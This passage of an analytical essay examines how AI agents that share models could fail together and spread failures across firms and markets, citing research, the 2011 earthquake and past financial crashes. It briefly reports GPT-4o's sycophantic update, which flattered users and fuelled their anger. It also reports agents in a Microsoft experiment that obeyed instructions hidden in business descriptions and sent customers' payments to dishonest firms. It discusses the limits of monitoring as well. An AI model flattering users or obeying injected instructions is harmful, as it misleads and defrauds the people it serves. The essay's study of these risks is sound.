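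The standard deviation still doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. The same values of *p* and *r* fit at least two very different patterns. In one, about 2,080 agents fail together roughly every three weeks and none fail on other days. In the other, about 80 agents fail independently on an ordinary day, and all 10,000 fail on about one day in 500. Firms might learn to cope with the first pattern. With the second, a full year of records has nearly an even chance of containing no day when all the agents fail.

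The value of 0.2 is invented. To estimate a real one, researchers would need to know when agents at many firms failed, and firms have little reason to publish that.

Using several models helps less if the models tend to fail on the same days. Suppose the 10,000 agents are divided equally among four models, and the correlation *r* between two agents on the same model is 0.2. If agents on different models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 445 to about 223. If the correlation between agents on different models is 0.1, it falls only to about 352.

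### Evidence that different models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

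Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

This agreement rate measures how often agents that failed did so in the same way, whereas the *r* in the formula depends on whether agents fail at the same times. Failing in the same way matters in a market because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

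The same researchers had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, around 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case good human recruiters would have rejected them too.

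Most of an agent's harder decisions have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 70 language models responded to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers suggest that shared data sources or training on other models' output could be causes, but say the true causes are unclear because developers keep the details of training private.

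Those similarity scores exaggerate the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones. They reanalysed responses from the original study and found that even answers expressing clearly different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs compared in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

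Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Agents could also converge on business decisions. If four fifths of the wholesalers' agents chose rapeseed oil to replace sunflower oil, rapeseed oil would soon run short as well. But these studies didn't test purchasing, and similar metaphors are fairly weak evidence that agents would make similar purchases.

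*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft experiment by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), simulated a market in which some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as smaller open models. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The researchers calculate that replying first generally gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

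Accepting the first adequate offer may do little harm on an ordinary day. But in a shortage, wholesalers' agents with this habit would all send their orders to whichever supplier answered fastest, and that supplier might not have enough oil. Wholesalers couldn't protect themselves by switching to another developer's model, because all the models tested had the same habit.

The models differed in other ways, though. When dishonest businesses hid instructions in their descriptions, some models, including GPT-4o, often sent them all the customers' payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. One small open model preferred whichever business came third in the search results, but the leading models showed almost no such preference. Variety among models would have protected this market against some failures but not others. The businesses were invented, and the agents did not learn from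 one purchase to the next. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### An update that reached every user

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

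According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began to go out on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. When one company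 tests a model for all its users, a flaw that the tests miss reaches all of them.

This update affected a chatbot, and it made one kind of bad answer more likely but didn't ruin every conversation. The same mechanism would apply to agents. If an update made purchasing agents more sycophantic, thousands of managers with a hunch about oil prices might find in the same week that their agents agreed with them.

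Central control also made the repair fast, because OpenAI could restore the old model for everybody in about a day. A thousand firms with separately trained models would each have had to find and fix the fault. A shared model therefore makes failures more likely to coincide, but it can also shorten them if somebody notices and the damage can be undone.

### The loss that remains however many agents there are

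Damage that can't be undone is central to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

In their simulation, something such as an attack pushes an agent into a dangerous state in 3% of its work sessions. Whether this happens depends on a score:

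√0.55 × *F* + √0.45 × *ε*

Here *F* is a random influence shared by all the agents, and *ε* is one that affects a single agent. Both follow the standard bell curve. An agent enters the dangerous state when its score falls below a cut-off, set so that this happens 3% of the time on average. In a large fleet the individual influences average out, so *F* determines the proportion of agents in the dangerous state. With these settings, that proportion is about 0.25% when *F* is at its middle value and at least 41% in the worst 1% of conditions, and neither figure shrinks as the fleet grows.

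Nagaraj and Lee express this as the reserve each agent needs to cover its recoverable financial losses at a 99% standard. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, and a still larger fleet would bring this closer to the average loss of $59. In a fleet of 256 agents that share a model, each needs $782. Pooling lowers the reserve per agent in this fleet too, but only to a minimum far above the average loss, however large the fleet becomes. This minimum has the same source as the *r* term in the variance formula.

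Inspecting a single agent would not reveal the problem. When the researchers raised the shared part of the score from 0.55 to 0.80, an agent that had met its individual safety limits still met all of them. The change affected only how many agents failed at the same time.

The paper's most contentious claim is that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the part of this minimum that comes from irreversible harm. Prevention here means making the dangerous action impossible or reducing dependence on a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this claim for a single agent and extend it to fleets. The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action and that recovery measures can't reduce the harm it causes. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these two assumptions. The proof also assumes that harms add up, that extra monitoring reduces recoverable harm by a constant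 proportion, and that the list of attack scenarios is finite, but these assumptions mainly keep the mathematics manageable.

Review can stop an irreversible action only if it happens before the action becomes final. If the wholesaler's bank holds large payments for a day, an employee has time to cancel a bad one, but if the payment is instant and final, a monitor can only detect the loss afterward.

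The paper's simulation is less strict than its proof. In the simulation, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines but can't examine everything when too many come at once. More review reduces irreversible catastrophes, but only to about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions, or 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions a year. This supports the more modest claim that monitoring lowers the risk but may leave it too high when the harm can't be reversed.

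Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them to any real market, so the $782 is not a real-world estimate. Some loss will remain in a large fleet whenever failures are positively correlated, but the paper does not show how large it would be in a real economy. They also argue that agents which defer to one another under stress could fail together without sharing a model, although that is a way for failure to spread rather than a common cause.

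### Copies with different work to do

Many developers would object that copies of one model don't behave as one system. A hospital, a bank and a wholesaler give their agents different instructions, records and tools, and even two wholesalers will have different customers and suppliers. An error that ruins one firm's orders might never occur at another.

This is partly right. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could change whether an agent succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to think of what most models would write and then do something else. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

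In a large fleet, the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of *r*, so it falls by a smaller proportion than the correlation does. If customisation halves *r* from 0.2 to 0.1, the standard deviation for 10,000 agents falls from 445 to about 315. Halving the standard deviation would require cutting *r* to a quarter of its original value.

Because of underspecification, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained separately differed a good deal on unfamiliar pictures. Firms that rent a provider's model don't get this variety, because they all get the same model. Firms that fine-tune it on their own records may recover some of the variety.

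Customisation probably reduces shared failures most between agents in different industries. A misread price list for cooking oil has no effect on an agent that books hospital appointments. Agents working for competing wholesalers are more likely to fail together, because they have similar instructions and records and face the same drought. The most likely pattern is therefore that failures are highly correlated within a trade and much less correlated between trades. A common cause could then disable food distribution without affecting most of the economy, unless that cause is widely shared, such as a bad update or a failed payment service.

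### The comparison with people

Human professionals also make the same mistakes at the same time, as when traders follow one another. Buyers at rival wholesalers read the same trade press, learned the business in similar ways and may all panic in the same week. There is very little evidence on whether agents' mistakes would be more correlated than those of the people they replace.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison, and the similarity it found may not be unique to models, since people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

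Agents whose failures are more correlated could also be worth using if they fail less often. In a second version of the hiring simulation, each firm had one job to fill. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each developer, even though these models were more alike than randomly selected ones, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

An example with invented numbers illustrates such a trade. Suppose 10,000 human buyers each make a serious mistake on 2% of days, and the correlation between any two buyers' mistakes is 0.05. Suppose the agents that replace them would each make one on only 0.5% of days, but with a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that mistakes happen only on bad days, when many buyers make them together. About 690 people would then make a mistake together every three or four days. With agents, bad days would come only about once every two months,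 but about 3,000 agents would make a mistake at once. A firm that compared its agent with its former staff would see only that mistakes had fallen from 2% of days to 0.5%.

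## How one failure causes the next

The fourth premise of the argument is that failures will spread between firms that do business with each other, even if their agents share no model, data or tools.

### From a misread price list to a shortage of milk

Take again the wholesaler whose agent misread a price list and ordered 1,200 cases of oil, twelve times too much.

Wrong information reaches other firms first. The supplier normally sells 1,000 cases a week, 100 to each of ten wholesalers. This week its agent receives orders for 2,100. If it has learned that a jump in orders means a jump in demand, it orders 2,100 cases from the refinery to replace what it is selling, plus another 1,100 to raise its reserve to one week of the new sales. The refinery's agent receives an order for 3,200 cases, more than three times the usual amount, even though shops have sold no more oil than before. Inspecting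 this order would not reveal the misread unit that led to it.

Goods and payments then fail to arrive. The supplier has 1,000 cases in its warehouse, and its agent fills the largest order first, so the other nine wholesalers get nothing. The first wholesaler gets an invoice ten times larger than usual. The bank's agent cuts the wholesaler's credit, and the wholesaler misses a payment to a dairy. In the dairy's records, customers who suddenly stopped paying were usually about to close, so the dairy's agent stops delivering. Shops run short of milk, although there is plenty of it.

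Price changes spread the problem to firms that have never dealt with the wholesaler. The supplier's agent raises the price of oil, rival suppliers follow, and a restaurant chain in another city pays more. In the records used to train the chain's agent, price rises like this followed bad harvests and lasted for months. This one would end soon after someone corrected the order, but the agent buys half a year's supply, which pushes the price up again.

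The people who should step in may also have too much to do. Suppose several agents detect something odd and ask the supplier's sales manager for help, much as Waymo's cars asked for help in the San Francisco power cut. She usually answers three queries a day, and now she has sixty. She starts approving orders without reading them, including one from a customer whose agent has made a mistake of its own. If many firms rely on the same software company for help, the queue there also delays firms that never trade with one another.

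Only the first of these agents has to malfunction. Each of the others responds in a way that would have been sensible in the situations it learned from, and its response makes the situation stranger for the next agent. Christiano described this link, in which failures push other systems out of their training distribution.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, *R*, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If a failing firm affects 30 others, and each has a 2% chance of failing as a result, then *R* = 30 × 0.02 = 0.6.

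One initial failure causes *R* more on average. Each of those causes another *R*, which adds *R*², and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

*T* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Everything after the 1 is *R* times the whole sum, so *T* = 1 + *R* × *T*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = 1/(1 − *R*)

The average total is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average total to 20. An economist who estimated *R* at 0.9, give or take 0.05, would know only that the average total is between about 7 and 20.

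These are averages, and most cascades are much smaller. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. With *R* at 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, and more than half involve only one or two failures. The standard deviation of cascade size is 30, three times the average, because a few cascades are very large. A firm could therefore see many mistakes cause no further failures even when the economy is close to the threshold.

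When *R* equals 1, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, so the average has no limit, although each cascade still dies out eventually. When *R* is above 1, a cascade may die out early by chance or keep growing until it runs short of working firms. At an *R* of 1.5, the chance that it keeps growing is about 58%. If failures strike firms at random in a large economy, a cascade that keeps growing also reaches about 58% of them. At an *R* of 1.1, both figures are about 18%.

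### When failures wear down everyone at once

The branching calculation tracks separate failures from firm to firm. High prices and queues for help affect many firms at once, so their effects are easier to track using *s*, the share of agents failing on a given day.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing by itself, and its chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of *s*. The share settles where

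*s* = 0.01 + 0.5*s*

Half of *s* must then equal 0.01, so *s* is 2%. If each point of *s* adds 0.95 points instead, the equation is

*s* = 0.01 + 0.95*s*

Now 5% of *s* equals 0.01, so *s* is 20%. The agents in these two economies would look identical if tested alone, since each fails 1% of the time. They differ only in how much they affect one another. That effect multiplies the 1% by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 in the first economy and by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in the second, following the same branching formula as before.

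The second economy gets there slowly. Suppose firms repair each failure within a day, and today's share of failing agents determines tomorrow's chance of failure. Starting from 1%, the share is 1.95% the next day and 2.85% the day after. It takes about 13 days to reach 10%, so someone watching the first few days might reasonably take it for a minor problem. If each percentage point of *s* added a full point to the next day's chance of failure, the share would rise by one point a day until every agent was failing. If each added more than a full point, the rise would get faster each day.

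These equations assume that the tenth failure does as much harm as the first. Spare stock and cash probably absorb the first few failures, so later ones do more damage. This can be described by a curved equation such as *s* = 0.01 + 2*s*². Starting from a low level, the share of failing agents settles at just over 1%, so agents appear to have hardly any effect on one another. If a drought raises the 0.01 to 0.05, the share settles at about 5.6%, and at 0.10 it settles at about 14%. Above 0.125, the equation has no solution, and the share grows until every agent is failing. People could see an economy come through several moderate shocks with little trouble and learn almost nothing about how it would handle a slightly larger one.

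### Errors passed between language models

Several experiments have measured how wrong information spreads between agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) arranged agents into six kinds of team, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and had them answer questions that required facts from several documents. They ran each question with and without a planted error, using three Qwen models. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

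Most errors that began with a single agent therefore did little damage, and a common cause did far more harm than a cascade. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points of accuracy when all the agents received one. The team's layout also mattered. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, a layout with many links between agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback.

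Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the spread. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input did, then combined these measurements along the team's links. The method adds up the effects that arrive after one step, two steps and so on, like a more detailed version of 1 + *R* + *R*². Its ranking of the test conditions, from least to most affected, had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. The predicted sizes were less dependable than the rankings. Doing the same for an economy would require knowing how each firm's agent responds to bad inputs, and firms would have to allow the tests.

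Errors spread much further in other experiments. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six widely differing frameworks for building teams of agents by planting an error in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams that included a reviewer. Repetition made this worse. For example, if each colleague who repeats a false claim has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, an agent that hears it from three colleagues has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of adopting it.

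How far an error spreads also depends on its kind. *OrchestraBench* (2026) describes 750 runs in which researchers planted one error at the start of a chain of three to seven Claude agents. Three kinds, which they call context pollution, conflicting outputs and premature action, corrupted every later stage. Ambiguous instructions spread less reliably, corrupting an average of 3.7 of a possible five later stages in the longest chains. A failed tool corrupted none, because the agent redid the calculation by hand. A likely reason for the difference is that a failed tool is obvious, while the next agent has no reason to check a wrong number that looks plausible.

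Errors that arise naturally may fade as an answer passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, without planting errors in these runs. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some true statements or added a few false ones.

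The difference may be partly due to what the later agents could see. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, every agent received the original question along with the earlier answers, so it could work from the question again. An agent in *From Spark to Fire* had to doubt something built into another agent's instructions. The supplier's agent is in a worse position than either, because it receives an order for 1,200 cases and can't check the wholesaler's shelves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that errors pass more easily when agents communicate in ordinary language instead of fixed formats, because a mistake can then look valid in more ways. It also warns that agents running on the same model are less able to correct one another.

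These teams are a poor model of an economy because one developer sets up all the agents, they work towards a common answer, and they hold no stock or money. Real firms may be better at stopping errors, since a supplier that might not get paid has a reason to question a strange order. But checking helps only against wrong information, and if the oil or the payment has not arrived, the next firm still has to cope without it.

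### Agents in charge of a supply chain

In the Beer Game, a training exercise from the 1960s, four players run a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. Unsold beer costs money to store, and unfilled orders carry a penalty. Players usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in customers' purchases causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain.

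In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. The agents played the 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer purchases each time. When the agents used Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, the retailer's orders varied little from game to game, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences between games also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 5 changes the stock and unfilled orders that every player faces in week 10.

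The researchers then held customers' purchases at four units a week throughout. Orders still diverged, so the agents' own decisions were enough to start the swings. *AIM-Bench* (2025), another test of language models as stock managers, measures the bullwhip effect as the ratio of the variability at one firm to that at the next. These ratios multiply along the supply chain, so if variability doubles at each step, it is eight times as high at the factory as at the retailer three steps below.

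Long and colleagues also had each agent choose its order by a majority vote among 10 or 100 attempts, but this did not make the orders steadier. They think the agents lacked a sound ordering policy. For example, the agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer that was already on its way. Like averaging the purchasing agent's drafts, voting does not remove such systematic errors.

On average, the agents still did better than people. Compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students, total costs were 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini. Earlier models such as GPT-4o mini had run up roughly double the students' costs. But GPT-5 mini's costs varied widely between games played under identical conditions, averaging 3,927 and reaching 8,644 in the worst game. A firm that judged the agents by a few good games could badly underestimate how high their costs might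 go.

Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs made the supply chain perform worse than it did with the untrained model. Training one shared model on the experience of all four firms cut the average cost with Qwen-3 4B from 1,585 to 952, but real suppliers and customers rarely share the information this requires. A spending cap was simpler and cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%, because an agent that ran out of beer could no longer respond with a huge order.

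People and agents seem to need different information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing data about stock reduced the swings in people's orders but didn't end them. Long and colleagues found that similar data helped their agents little and often made the swings worse. Telling the agents what customers were buying that week, however, reduced costs.

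The game leaves out much of what could help or harm a real firm. A player who runs out of beer can't buy from someone else, and there are no prices, banks or bankruptcies. The game provides good evidence that agents can turn small differences into large ones without any outside shock, but little evidence of how often this would happen between firms.

### When a local shock matters to the whole economy

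A single firm's failure rarely has a noticeable effect on a country's total output. Suppose a country has 10,000 firms of equal size, and each firm's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%. Most of this variation cancels out, so total output has a standard deviation of only 10% ÷ √10,000 = 0.1%. But if one supplier has a weight of 5% in total output, its variation alone would typically move the total by 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

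Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2012 how links between firms give some firms more weight in the economy than others. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) summarises the result: a shock to a supplier that many firms depend on has a larger effect than a shock to a supplier at the edge of the network, so shocks to small firms don't cancel it out. An AI agent's mistake at a refinery with many customers would therefore matter more than the same mistake at one of those customers.

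Hulten's theorem, a standard result from 1978, gives the size of the effect when markets work efficiently:

change in total output ≈ (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × change in its productivity

The formula counts sales to other firms as well as sales to consumers, so it already includes part of the knock-on effect. If a producer with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by about 0.4%. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and electricity generation each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. According to the theorem, equal shocks to them should do equal damage, but most people would expect losing electricity to be far worse.

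The theorem is accurate only for small shocks, because it treats the producer's share of GDP as fixed. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its price proportionally more than it reduces the quantity sold. Buyers spend more on it, so its share grows, and each further drop in productivity reduces GDP by more than the one before. Suppose an input's sales rise from 2% to 6% of GDP as its productivity falls by 10%. Hulten's formula gives a loss of 0.2%, while using the average share of 4% gives 0.4%. Baqaee and Farhi applied this kind of correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s, which raised the estimated loss of world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

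Buyers can replace a supplier more easily with another firm in the same industry than with one in a different industry. A restaurant can buy oil from another wholesaler, but it can't use flour in place of oil. Baqaee and Farhi note that this tends to soften shocks to single firms and worsen shocks to whole industries. Agent failures are therefore more serious when they are correlated within an industry. If all the oil wholesalers' agents fail in the same week, the shock resembles the loss of an industry.

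These models describe an economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand. They don't include mistaken orders or unpaid invoices, so they can't predict whether a cascade would start. But they suggest that its cost would depend on which goods ran short, and that estimates based on small disruptions would understate the cost of large ones.

### The Japanese earthquake of 2011

The best measurements of how disruption spreads between real firms come from Japan's 2011 earthquake. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) traced its effects on firms outside the affected area. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, so any losses elsewhere would have to come largely through trade between firms.

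The researchers used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, covering roughly half of all Japanese firms and almost all of those with more than five employees. They compared firms close to the disaster in this trading network with more distant ones. In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower at firms with a customer there. The gap was smaller for firms two steps away, at 2.8 points for customers of the affected firms' customers and 2.1 points for suppliers of their suppliers.

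The loss per firm shrank with distance, but more firms are two steps away than one, so the total can still be large. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. In a version of their model without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction was 0.21 points, so the links slightly more than doubled the damage. Treating the ratio of these figures as 1/(1 − *R*) gives an *R* of about 0.55. The comparison is loose because the study measured lost output instead of counting failures, and the lower figure still includes trade among firms inside the area.

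The loss of 0.47 percentage points of growth was serious but well within the normal range. Japan's growth had averaged 0.6% a year over the previous decade, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers expect that a major earthquake in the Tokai region, a centre of Japanese manufacturing, could do considerably more harm.

A cascade of failing agents would differ from the earthquake in the study. The earthquake destroyed factories, which take a long time to rebuild, while someone can cancel a mistaken order in minutes. But everyone in Japan knew about the earthquake, so a firm that received a strange order or no delivery could guess why, and people at both firms could discuss what to do. If an agent misread a price list, firms might take days to find out where the trouble began.

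### Buffers, checks and other suppliers

A purchasing manager might find the story of the oil and the milk far-fetched. The supplier would call to check an order twelve times the usual size. The dairy would give an old customer another week to pay, and the other wholesalers would have some oil in stock or buy it elsewhere. Firms make mistakes every day, but very few spread far.

The evidence mostly supports her. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, an error given to one agent usually did little harm. In an early version of the earthquake study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the affected area tended to form new trading links. They also found that firms can replace one supplier's inputs with another's to some extent, though they can't easily replace inputs in general with more labour and equipment. *R* must also normally be below one, because otherwise ordinary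 mistakes would regularly grow into crises. But the calculation at 0.9 shows that we can't tell how far below one it is from a record of small cascades.

Protections of this kind are powerful because the chances of getting past each one multiply. Suppose a bad order or missed delivery gets past a partner's checks 20% of the time and exceeds its reserves 25% of the time, and the partner has no other supplier 40% of the time. If these are independent, the partner fails in 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2% of cases. With 30 partners each, a failure directly causes 0.6 more on average (*R* = 0.6), which leads to an average total of 2.5 failures, including the first.

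The same multiplication raises the risk when all the protections weaken together. In a drought, the three figures might rise to 30%, 50% and 60%. Each increase looks modest, but together they make the partner fail in 9% of cases and raise *R* to 2.7.

Checks become harder to use for a similar reason. In an ordinary week, a supplier might receive ten orders of more than five times the usual size, eight of them mistakes. It can safely hold all ten until someone phones to confirm them. During a shortage, it might receive 200 such orders, 20 of them mistakes. Holding them all would delay 180 genuine orders and itself cause missed deliveries, but relaxing the check would let more mistakes through.

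Switching supplier protects one wholesaler well, but it can fail when everyone does it. If nine wholesalers without oil all turn to the same second supplier, that firm's agent faces a jump in orders much like the one that misled the first supplier's agent. Some goods have no second supplier. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Barrot and Sauvagnat of natural disasters in the United States, which found that disruption to a supplier also hurt its customers' other suppliers, but only when the input it made was specialised and hard to replace. If a restaurant can't get oil from anyone, it closes its kitchen and stops buying milk too.

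## Financial markets as the best-studied case

Financial markets are a better place to study how failures spread, partly because exchanges record the time of every trade, which lets investigators work out who sold first. Mistaken orders and missed deliveries are mostly recorded in private accounts, so outsiders can seldom reconstruct what happened. Programs have placed a large share of financial trades for many years, and a chain of reactions that might take weeks in the food trade can be over in minutes. Traders who have never dealt with one another react to the same prices and other signals. Many trade with borrowed money, so a loss can force them to sell even when they think selling is a mistake.

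Most of these features also make cascades more likely. A cascade in a market is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but weaker evidence that it would work among firms that decide slowly and borrow little.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative funds choose shares by statistical rules. A long/short fund buys the shares that rank high under its rules and sells short the ones that rank low, meaning that it borrows those shares, sells them and has to buy them back later. It makes money if the shares it bought do better than the ones it sold short, whether the market rises or falls.

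In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of these funds suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) traces the losses to funds with similar portfolios reducing their positions at the same time. The funds' rules had been fitted to years in which this had not happened. In an earlier paper on the same events, Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed the normal curve, a loss of even seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years. It is far more likely that the standard deviation had been calculated from calmer times and no longer described the market.

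Borrowing explains how the selling led to more selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. The shares it holds fall by 2% and the ones it sold short rise by 2%. It loses $8 million on each side, a total of 16% of its own money, which leaves it with $84 million. To get back to four dollars of positions on each side for every dollar of its own, it has to cut each side to 4 × $84 million = $336 million. It therefore sells $56 million of the shares it holds, which are now worth $392 million, and buys back $72 million of the shares it sold short, which are now worth $408 million. Both trades push prices further against every fund with similar positions, and those funds then have to cut too.

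Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' books, so they simulated portfolios built on five common valuation factors. They found signs that the cuts began in July and continued until the end of the year. Trading records pointed to a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 pm. They also simulated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers for a small margin. This strategy lost heavily during the week but made money before and after it. They infer that real market makers withdrew starting on 8 August, leaving the funds with fewer buyers when they needed them most.

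No exchange halted trading. The worst of the selling eased by the end of the week, and prices partly recovered on Friday 10 August, too late for funds that had already sold. Hedge funds don't publish daily results, so any figure for the total cost is an estimate. Some of the funds may have used machine learning, but similar portfolios and borrowed money are enough to explain what happened.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

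On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, a US fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

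That rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts for seconds, bought the first batches and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster.

A simple equation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *V* be the number of contracts that would change hands each minute without the program, and suppose that each contract the program sells adds *k* trades to the volume as it passes from trader to trader. The program's sales per minute, *S*, then settle where

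*S* = 0.09 × (*V* + *kS*)

which gives

*S* = 0.09*V* ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*)

If *V* is 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute when *k* is 1, about 1,640 when *k* is 5, and 9,000 when *k* is 10. When *k* is above about 11, sales rise every minute and never level off. The formula is the one for cascades, with 0.09*k* in place of the branching ratio. The 9% is the only real figure in this example, but the official report describes something similar. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, almost half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

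The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Trading in individual shares broke down in a different way. Many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, which protected each firm from acting on bad data. When many systems stopped together, few genuine offers to buy remained, and some orders to sell were filled at placeholder bids of a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, but they did not cancel sales at half price.

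The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and regained most of that before the close. The cause is still disputed. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that day with no intention of completing them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the fall is unclear. The selling program followed a fixed rule and learned nothing, and neither explanation depends on the other programs having learned anything.

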